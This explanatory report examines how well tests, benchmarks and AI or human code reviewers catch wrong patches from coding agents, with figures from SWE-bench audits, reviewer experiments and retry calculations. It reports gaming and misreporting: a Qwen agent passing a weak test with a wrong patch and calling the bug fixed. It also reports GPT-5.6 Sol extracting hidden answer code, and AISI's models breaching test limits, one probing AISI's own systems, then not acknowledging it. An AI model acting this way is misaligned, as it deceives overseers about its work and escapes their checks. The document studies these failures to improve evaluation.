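A patch can be wrong even when the right test runs, failing before the fix and passing after it. Gao's clearest example comes from Django's command-line tools, which print messages through a small wrapper around the real output. Programs often hold text in memory before displaying it, and calling `flush()` should send it immediately. Calling `flush()` on the wrapper had no effect on the real output, so a message such as "Working..." might not appear while the command was working. The task was to make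 `flush()` take effect.

The official test replaces the real output with a mock, which is a stand-in that records every call made to it. The test then does four things in order:

1. It writes "Working..." through the wrapper.
2. It calls `flush()` on the wrapper.
3. It writes "OK" through the wrapper.
4. It asserts that something has called the mock's own `flush()`.

On the original code, no call reaches the mock and the test fails. The official fix makes the wrapper pass the call on, so the second step reaches the mock and the test passes.

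An agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B left the wrapper's `flush()` unchanged and instead made the wrapper flush the output after every write. The second step still has no effect, but the first and third steps each flush the mock. The assertion doesn't distinguish these calls from the one it was written to detect, so the test passes. The patch also passed the additional official checks that Gao ran, and the agent reported the problem as fixed. Agents using another model, Devstral Small 2, wrote correct patches.

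| Version | Official test | Does `flush()` reach the output? | Does writing to an output with no `flush()` work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fails | No | Yes |
| Official fix | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | No | No |
| Devstral's patches | Passes | Yes | Yes |

In a demonstration, Qwen's patch would probably look right because every message written through the wrapper appears immediately. The fault shows when other code writes directly to the underlying output and then calls the wrapper's `flush()`, which still sends nothing. The patch also breaks writing to outputs that have no `flush()` of their own. The original code could write to them, but Qwen's patch tries to flush them after every write and raises an error.

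A better test clears the mock's record after the first write, calls `flush()`, and checks the record before anything else happens. When Gao did this, Qwen's patch failed, while the official fix and Devstral's patches passed.

The official test can also pass without the operation it is meant to check. When Gao removed the test's call to `flush()`, the official fix still passed, probably because Python flushes the wrapper when discarding it.

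This is one wrong patch on one task, which the Qwen agent produced under two different sets of instructions. Gao doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

### How many passing patches are wrong

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, some aimed at relevant lines of code that the earlier tests never ran. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed, then wrote tests to reject them, a form of mutation testing. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted the published verdicts for all 39 agents and found that the new tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of 14,446 passing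 patches.

Running more of the code exposed wrong patches on few additional tasks. A first round of generated tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had never run raised this to 198, and adding tests based on the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. Many of the faults were evidently in code that the tests already ran but didn't check closely enough.

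It is debatable whether all the rejected patches are wrong. One task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches omitted the conversion, so they work with a text password but fail if someone has entered it as a number, such as 12345. The original test used only a text password, and the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numbers, so a reviewer could reasonably call this a bug or an unstated requirement.

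The new tests are based on the official fixes, so they can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the official fix, and corrected them. Without those tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Shen and colleagues studied a sample of Django patches and, after correcting some labels, counted 55 as wrong. For 32 of these, a model judged that the request might not require what the failing test checked. If the same proportion held for all the rejected patches, about 8% of passing patches would be wrong even without counting the disputed cases. This is a rough extrapolation from one project.

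These figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for the original tests. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, and 11,041 of those 15,000 attempts passed. The estimates below assume that every attempt that failed was wrong.

| Which rejections count as wrong | Passing patches that are wrong | Wrong patches that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 19.8% | 36% | 2.8 |
| All except those on the 53 tasks | 15.2% | 30% | 3.4 |
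| Only those beyond dispute | about 8% | 18% | 5.5 |

If some of the failed attempts were actually correct, the ratios would be lower. They are already low considering that the agents never saw the tests, and they overlap with those of the screenshot judges in Sun and colleagues' study of computer tasks. One likely reason is that many of these agents had already tested their own work, so the wrong patches they submitted tended to have faults that were hard to find.

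An agent's own test runs are even weaker evidence. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) took the first passing test run in each of 893 sessions with the model Qwen3.6-27B and checked whether the patch at that moment would pass the benchmark's hidden tests.

| What the agent had run | Share of sessions | Patches that failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module where the hidden tests belong | 52% | 28% |
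| Other tests in the project | 21% | 40% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 40% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 30% |

Even when the agent chose the right test file and every test in it passed, 28% of its patches were wrong by the benchmark's standard. The benchmark adds its hidden tests to that file only at scoring, so the agent had mostly run old tests, which would also pass with an empty patch. With one of the two agent programs studied, 25% to 34% of sessions with a passing test run had a wrong patch at the time, and only 2% to 6% went on to correct it. These results come from one open model and may not hold for stronger ones.

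### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audits show the opposite error. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviews found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. The percentage is presumably lower among problems that models solve easily, but these flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

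The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that enforced an unnecessary detail. One task was to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the task description never mentions that name. If an agent solves the problem with a function that has a different name, the test file crashes on import. Gao would call that result "unknown", but the benchmark counts it as a failure. The original code has no such function either, so every test in the file "fails before the fix", whatever it checks. Somebody has to read the error message to be sure that an initial failure is meaningful.

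In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

Some models pass unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A pass on such a task may reflect the model's training data rather than its ability to solve the problem. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

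OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Many tests were too strict, but some were too weak, and the engineers chose weak coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

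Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks, although only 66% to 73% were sound. A model must therefore have passed broken tasks that made up at least 8% to 14% of the total. The tests may have been weak, or the model may have guessed an unstated detail or seen the solution before. Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they strengthened the tests for 150 tasks. The agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so the harder benchmark did not have better tests.

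A team using agents on its own code has an advantage over a benchmark because it can look at a failure and change the test. If an agent keeps failing one test, the team may want to check whether the request contains enough information to pass it.

### Retrying until the tests pass

If an unreliable agent retries until its work passes the tests, it will finish more work, but the share of that work that is correct has a limit that more attempts cannot raise.

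Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct, s the share of correct attempts that pass, and f the share of wrong attempts that pass. Then c × s of all attempts are correct and pass, while (1 − c) × f are wrong and pass. The precision, which is the share of passing attempts that are correct, is therefore:

precision = cs ÷ (cs + (1 − c)f)

If the agent starts again after each failure, with the same chances every time, each attempt passes with probability a = cs + (1 − c)f. The probability that the first pass comes on attempt k and is correct is (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹ × cs, because k − 1 failures must come before it. Summing over every k gives cs ÷ a, which is the same precision as before, regardless of how many attempts failed first.

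Take a hard task with c = 0.05, a test that passes all correct work, so s = 1, and one that passes a tenth of wrong work, so f = 0.1. The precision is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.095), or 34%. For a hundred such tasks:

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with accepted work | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 54.3 | 18.7 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 79.1 | 27.3 | 51.8 |
| 20 | 95.6 | 33.0 | 62.7 |

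With twenty attempts per task, nearly every task has work that passed its tests, but about two thirds of that work is wrong. Testing still helps, since only 5% of all attempts were correct, compared with about a third of the work that passed. But the person receiving the work sees a passing result almost every time and can't tell from it whether the work is correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that retrying until a solution passes the tests cannot raise accuracy above a ceiling, because retries don't make the tests less likely to accept a wrong solution. For most of the models they tested, they generated at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used the exercises' original tests to accept or reject solutions and a much larger set of tests to decide which were really correct.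 Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had. The argument doesn't depend on the models tested, which are now old.

In practice, tasks differ in difficulty, so retries can even lower precision. Suppose half the tasks are like the one above and the other half are easier, with c = 0.5 and the same test. On the first attempt, most of the accepted work comes from the easy tasks, and 79% of it is correct. With unlimited retries, more of the accepted work comes from the hard tasks, where most of it is wrong, and the correct share overall falls to 63%.

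Whether to continue therefore depends on how much harm a wrong delivery does. At a precision of 34%, accepting work is worthwhile only if that harm is less than about half the benefit of a correct delivery. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts were free, and it could be zero for weak models.

Better tests help much more. In the example above, reducing f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises precision from 34% to 84%. If f is zero, as it is when a sound proof checker accepts a proof of the right statement, the only drawback of retries is the computing cost.

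### When the test becomes the target

The formula assumes that f stays the same across attempts, but f may rise if the agent can see the tests and adjust its work to pass them. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with visible tests, revision added more wrong patches than correct ones to the set that passed, which suggests such a rise.

Training can have a similar effect on a larger scale. Developers often train coding agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass the tests and makes the model more likely to produce similar work. If a wrong patch passes, the training rewards that too. When Liu and colleagues strengthened weak tests in their training tasks, the model appeared to master fewer of those tasks but did better on problems outside the training set.

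An agent can also pass tests without doing the work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

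METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

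The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar behaviour more widely. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set limits. Every model analysed tried to go outside those limits in some runs, and more capable models did not consistently do so more or less often. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the automatic monitor it used to find these attempts may have missed some. A setup error made one test impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

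When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume they intended to deceive, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

Ordinary programming work rarely has a hidden answer to copy, so these rates shouldn't be applied to it directly. But a coding agent often has permission to edit the tests used to check its work, which is an easier way to cheat. A team can keep the final tests where the agent can't read or change them, and run them from a clean copy of the project after the agent has finished. The team can also check the agent's changes for edits to test files and build settings, and for code that returns the expected answers without computing them.

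## Reviews by people and by other models

Tests cover only the cases someone wrote down. A reviewer, whether a person or another AI model, can think of other cases and ask whether the change does what the requester meant. Many teams therefore want an approving review as well as a passing build before merging. How much the approval adds depends on what the reviewer could see, what they checked, and how often they approve incorrect work.

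### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer usually starts with the diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, and the author's description of the change. The reviewer often also has the original request and a log of the tests that ran. Some reviewers read only this material, while others open the rest of the project or run the program.

A diff shows only what the author changed, so a reviewer has to think of a missing behaviour to notice that it is missing. The Django guard that let the number 1 through shows how hard this can be. The guard was for `isnull`, a lookup that selects records by whether a field is empty. The diff adds the condition `not in (True, False)` in the right place, along with a test, and the condition reads exactly like the rule in the request. To see the fault, a reviewer has to remember that Python's `in` compares values for equality, so 1 matches `True`. Trying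 the lookup with 1 takes seconds, but nothing in the diff points to that value, so the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

Omissions were the most common fault in Guo and colleagues' study. Of the 101 defective runs by GPT-5.4, 76 left out required behaviour, 9 broke something that had worked before, and 16 changed no code at all. Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, accepted all nine patches with omissions that it reviewed from the diff alone. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of defects from the diff. Even with the full record of the agent's work, one mid-sized model caught only 17% of omissions.

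The researchers also created 15 omissions by deleting one branch of logic from a correct patch. Llama caught 7% of them and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. When the researchers told the models what was missing, both caught all 15. The models could evidently judge a gap once someone pointed it out, but had trouble finding it themselves.

### Unchecked notes and test results

An obvious remedy is to prepare notes for the reviewer. Guo and colleagues built a pipeline that arranges the changed code by requirement and lists work that may be missing, without checking whether it is missing. They gave these notes to six models, then repeated the reviews with the results of the official tests, in a format they had chosen for each model using a separate set of patches. The table covers 122 patches, 90 of them defective.

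| Reviewer | Defective patches rejected, with notes | Acceptable patches rejected, with notes | Defective patches rejected, with test results | Acceptable patches rejected, with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
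| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the notes, models that rejected more defective patches also rejected more acceptable ones. Llama rejected acceptable patches slightly more often than defective ones, so its rejections did not help identify defects. A list of possible gaps seems to make a reviewer more suspicious of every patch, whether or not the gaps are real. Larger models did not consistently catch more defects, and the largest open model in the table caught the fewest.

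When given the official test results, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 judged all 122 patches correctly. This is an upper bound, because the same tests define which patches count as defective, so a reviewer could get a perfect score by copying the result. The experiment does show that small models can usually, but not always, act on decisive evidence. Qwen-2.5 72B still rejected nearly half of the acceptable patches. In wrongful rejections that the researchers examined on another set, the reviewer wrote that the tests had failed while citing evidence that they had passed. An automatic rule should therefore handle decisive test results, without asking a model to interpret them.

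A team reviewing new work has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also built a version that works without them. It goes through four stages and stops at the first that gives an answer:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. If the patch causes an error that automatic analysis of the code can detect, reject.
3. Have a model write a test for the requested behaviour, and keep the test only if it fails on the original code. Accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
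4. If no usable test results, ask Llama to vote five times, and abstain if the majority is uncertain or the vote is tied.

On 121 of the 122 patches, this system rejected 76% of the defective ones but also 66% of the acceptable ones, so a defective patch was only about 1.15 times as likely to be rejected as an acceptable one. The first three stages decided only 36 cases. The other 85 went to Llama, which produced 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. Passing a generated test was also weak evidence that a patch was correct. Only 30% of the patches accepted on that basis were correct, compared with 26% of the whole set.

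### Reviewers that can run the code

Llama could judge only from what the pipeline gave it. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested stronger reviewers with more to work from. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 Django patches at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. Each reviewer had the original request and a copy of the project with the patch applied, and could write and run tests. They were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong according to the SWE-ABS tests and a later check of the labels.

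| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches accepted, of 35 | Likelihood ratio | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 33 (94%) | 1.4 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 33 (94%) | 2.0 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 33 (94%) | 2.1 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 33 (94%) | 1.4 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 32 (91%) | 1.5 | $0.027 |
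| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 32 (91%) | 1.9 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 33 (94%) | 1.2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 28 (80%) | 1.3 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 31 (89%) | 1.7 | $0.008 |

In every setting, the reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Across all nine settings, they accepted 290 of 495 wrong patches and 288 of 315 correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. An acceptance would therefore raise a 60% estimate that a patch is correct to about 70%, as much as the illustrative demonstration did at the start. A rejection is stronger evidence, because the reviewers rejected 41% of wrong patches and 9% of correct ones. It would lower the same 60% estimate to about 24%.

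More effort improved the reviews, especially between low and medium for Opus. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without recorded thinking, and 6 of those were wrong. But even the best setting would improve a typical set of accepted patches only modestly. If one patch in six is wrong before review, as SWE-ABS suggests for Django patches that pass the original tests, 91% of the patches Opus accepts at high effort would be correct, compared with 83% without a reviewer.

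Reviewers often found the defect but still judged the patch acceptable. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the written feedback named the defect that made it wrong, and in another 64 it named part of the defect. Someone who read only the verdict would have missed these warnings.

These reviewers may have been right to accept some of the patches counted as wrong, because the labels on 32 of them are disputed. Without those 32, the reviewers accepted 102 of 207 wrong patches, or 49%, and the ratio rises to about 1.9. On the six patches where the request clearly required the tested behaviour, Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one. Six patches are too few to estimate a rate, and a single model judged what the requests required. Still, the 45% figure probably overstates how often a good reviewer misses a clear fault.

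Familiarity with the project didn't help Opus. Given only the request, it could reproduce all the new lines of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues, so it had probably seen many of these fixes in training. At high effort it accepted 57% of the wrong patches on issues whose fix it fully remembered, and 31% on the others. It may have compared the patch with the fix it remembered and accepted the patch because the two were similar. The remembered issues may also be harder to review.

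Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which has a commercial interest in AI review because its software runs this kind of review on every code submission. However, the main result is hardly favorable to AI review. The team registered its plan for the Opus experiment in advance and published its data, although the labels were corrected after the reviews.

Other reviewers are too strict. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. The models saw each module in isolation and had no simulator. Asking for their reasoning before the verdict produced the largest improvement. A team can't assume that its own reviewer is too lenient or too strict, so it needs to test the reviewer on some patches known to be correct and some known to be wrong.

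The explanation for a rejection also needs checking. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty programs from one set of exercises, it described the symptom correctly 98.2% of the time but identified the type of bug only 59.1% of the time. A developer who trusted the diagnosis could change the wrong thing. The reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment supported their rejections better. Of the 232 rejections, 216 included a specific input with its output, or a command with its result, which a developer can rerun.

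### Finding a bug and blocking the change

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging figures. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Each task contains a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half someone found it afterwards. The agent isn't told that there is a bug. It succeeds if a panel of three models judges that one of its five most important comments identifies the bug.

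The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Because progress is this rapid, older studies of AI review may understate what current models can do.

CRBugBench's measure is more generous than the one in Shen and colleagues' experiment, because a reviewer gets credit for mentioning a bug even if it would have approved the change. In 495 reviews of wrong patches, the Claude 5.5 reviewers rejected the patch only 41% of the time, but they named the defect in 257 reviews (52%) and at least part of it in 69%. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from this difference in measures. CRBugBench also has no set of correct changes, so it can't be used to measure how often an agent raises a false alarm or to calculate a likelihood ratio.

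The models' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private code collections at one company. In the open-source tasks, 46.1% of bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 22.8% in the private ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or what happens when the program runs. This difference explained about a fifth of the fall. The private code also can't have been in the models' training data. A company that relies on the open-source figure is likely to overestimate how well the models will perform on its own code.

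Across the six strongest models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

In one task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The models relied on asserted evidence, the author's account of the code, when they were supposed to check that account. A reviewer who reads the request and the code before the author's description may be less likely to make this mistake, though comments inside the code are harder to avoid.

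*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of nine review systems caught only about a third of known defects. There are several reasons for the lower figure. The systems used older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and most either made a single call to a model with the diff or had the model criticise and revise its own review. All the defects came from bug reports filed after the faulty change was merged, so none were the easier kind that a human reviewer had already caught. Each task also had only one labelled defect, so finding a different real bug did not count, although CRBugBench has the same limitation.

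The models and the choice of bugs probably account for most of the gap. Both benchmarks tested GPT-5-mini, which found 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2 when it revised its own review, and 33.4% of the bugs in the CRBugBench tasks where people found the bug only after merging. The two sets of bugs differ, so the similarity of these scores may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the same CRBugBench bugs.

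Pereira and colleagues also measured how many comments a developer could act on. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, scored 78.0% on this measure but found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would have thought well of it, even though it missed more than nine in ten of the known defects.

### How much people miss

Human reviewers miss bugs too, but there are few good figures on how many. The most favourable come from formal inspections, which Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), Fagan reported that inspections found most errors before testing began, and up to 80% in some cases. But his method involved trained moderators, preparation, meetings, written checklists and a follow-up to confirm the repairs. In most reviews today, one or two colleagues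 read the diff when they have time, often without knowing why the author made the change.

Yang, He and colleagues write that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs in CRBugBench. They took half the tasks from bugs that reviewers caught and half from bugs that reviewers missed, which mostly explains the figure. The two groups were also about equal in size before that selection, but neither includes bugs that nobody found, and a project's own policies affect the balance. The figure is at best a rough sign that missing a bug is normal for human reviewers on well-run projects.

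Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment to test whether an AI review helps a person review code better. They planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. Each developer could review up to three programs, under different conditions: with no help, starting from a review by GPT-4, or starting from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote the reviews for the last condition themselves but presented them as automatic.

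Developers given GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it raised. They reported more minor problems than developers without help, but no more serious ones. They tended to look at the places flagged in the review, whereas developers working alone commented on a much wider range of places. GPT-4's review saved them no time. Even the complete review saved none, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

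GPT-4 is now an old model, and a model that found more of the serious bugs might well lead to better reviews. The effect on attention is more likely to persist, because it also appeared with the complete review. If the model misses a fault, a person who starts from its comments has less reason to look for that fault than someone reviewing alone.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They found that most received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing when there was any. When people took part, they were often giving an agent instructions rather than assessing its work. Human comments on a change therefore don't establish that a person reviewed it.

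Review is better in the open-source AI research projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined, but it is getting worse. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. For pull requests with a trace of AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the others. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or automatic tools may now be making the simpler remarks, and you can't tell which from an approval.

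### When a second reviewer adds little

If one reviewer accepts 45% of wrong patches, a team might ask for two approvals. The benefit depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts a share p of wrong patches, and let r be the correlation between their verdicts on those patches, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. Then:

share of wrong patches that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

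If two reviewers each accept 45% of wrong patches and their errors are independent, both will accept about 20% (0.45²) of them. If the reviewers always agree, both will accept the same 45%, and the second review won't catch any more wrong patches.

In multiversion programming, several people write the same program separately in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Guo and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment on this method by Knight and Leveson as a warning that pieces of work created together may fail in the same way. For AI models, they cite Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), on how a judge becomes less useful when its errors are related to those of the model it judges.

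In the published results of Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same wrong patches. They both accepted 21, or 38%, which implies a correlation of about 0.57. Requiring both approvals would reduce false acceptances from 47% with Opus alone to 38% and raise the likelihood ratio from 2.0 to at most 2.3. Independent reviewers would have raised it to about 3.5.

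Some of this agreement may be justified, since both models may have rightly accepted patches with disputed labels. But the same patches tended to get past every reviewer. The researchers had left out three patches by mistake and later had all three models review them at every effort level. Two of the patches were wrong, and the models accepted them in all 18 reviews.

Asking the same model again may add even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a reviewer that always misses the same kind of error would also repeat its verdicts.

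A different model is more likely to notice something new, though it may also introduce errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 as writers and reviewers of solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewers could rewrite a draft but couldn't run it, and the researchers then ran hidden tests on the final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
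|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Codex | None | 83 | – | – |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 26 | 5 |

Claude's review of its own drafts made no overall difference, and review by Codex, which wrote weaker programs on these problems, made Claude's drafts worse. Codex improved its own drafts considerably, so a model doesn't necessarily repeat all its mistakes when it reviews its own work. Codex's drafts improved most with Claude's review, but Claude working alone did slightly better than that pair at about half the cost. In this experiment, a team with access to both models would have been better off having Claude write the program.

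Combining reviews without rewriting the code avoids breaking correct drafts, but the gains can still be small. When Yang, He and colleagues had an agent merge three independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of bugs found rose by about 3.5 percentage points, at roughly three and a half times the cost. Using three different models raised it by about 2.5 points. Telling a single reviewer to be more comprehensive raised it by about 5 points at almost no extra cost. But *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different models over repeating one, so the value of variety probably depends on the models and the task.

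People may make more varied mistakes than language models do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which the mistakes of verifiers written by language models clustered tightly, while human mistakes were more widely spread. In CRBugBench, human reviewers were better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

But people and models still share some blind spots. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, the two rates would be about the same. Yang, He and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but that figure results from how they built the benchmark. Half of the bugs are ones that people had caught, and the agent found 64.2% of the other half.

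The calculation also assumes that seeing the agent's comments would not change the human reviews. But the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment changed where they looked when they had a model's review. A team that wants two separate opinions should therefore have the person finish a first pass before reading the model's review.

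## Tests that are harder to pass by accident

With ordinary tests, as with reviews, somebody has to think of the input that would expose a fault. Four methods depend less on this foresight: checking that rules hold for generated inputs, breaking the code on purpose, comparing two programs, and reusing tests that other people wrote.

Suppose an agent writes a function that splits a restaurant bill. The function divides the total by the number of people, rounds to the nearest cent and charges everyone that amount. The agent's test checks that $90 split among 3 people comes to $30 each, and it passes.

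### Property-based testing

A property is a rule that should hold for every valid input, such as "the shares add up to the total". In property-based testing, the tester supplies the rule and a description of valid inputs, here a total in whole cents and at least one person. A tool then generates hundreds of bills, runs the function on each and checks the rule. If a bill breaks the rule, the tool usually looks for a simpler bill that also breaks it and reports that one. Otherwise it reports how many bills passed.

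The agent's function breaks the rule when it splits $100 among three people, because each share rounds to $33.33 and the three shares add up to $99.99. When it splits $200, each share rounds up to $66.67 and the restaurant collects a cent too much. The tester can detect both errors without knowing the correct shares. With three people, two thirds of possible totals break the rule, so random inputs would expose the fault almost immediately. The agent's own test happened to use a total that divides evenly.

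A function can obey a rule and still be wrong. Charging one person $100 and the other two nothing also adds up to the total. A second rule, that no two shares may differ by more than a cent, excludes this. If there is also exactly one share per person, the rules settle almost everything. Let T be the total in cents and n the number of people. Everyone must pay either m cents or m + 1 cents, and if k people pay the larger amount, then:

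T = nm + k, with k smaller than n

So m is the whole-number result of dividing T by n, and k is the remainder. If 3 people split $100, or 10,000 cents, m is 3,333 and k is 1, so one person pays $33.34 and two pay $33.33. The rules determine everything except who pays the extra cent. Few real functions have such a complete set of simple rules.

The description of valid inputs can also hide a fault. If the tool generates only whole-dollar totals and parties of 1, 2, 4 or 5, every bill divides evenly into cents and the faulty function always passes. An agent that writes both the function and the rule might allow the sum to be "within two cents" of the total, which sounds reasonable but accepts $99.99. But rules and input descriptions are usually much shorter than the code, so a person can check them more easily.

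### How much a clean run shows

Suppose the function passes 300 independent random trials. If it fails on a proportion p of inputs, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A function that failed on at least 1% of inputs would therefore pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time, so passing them gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

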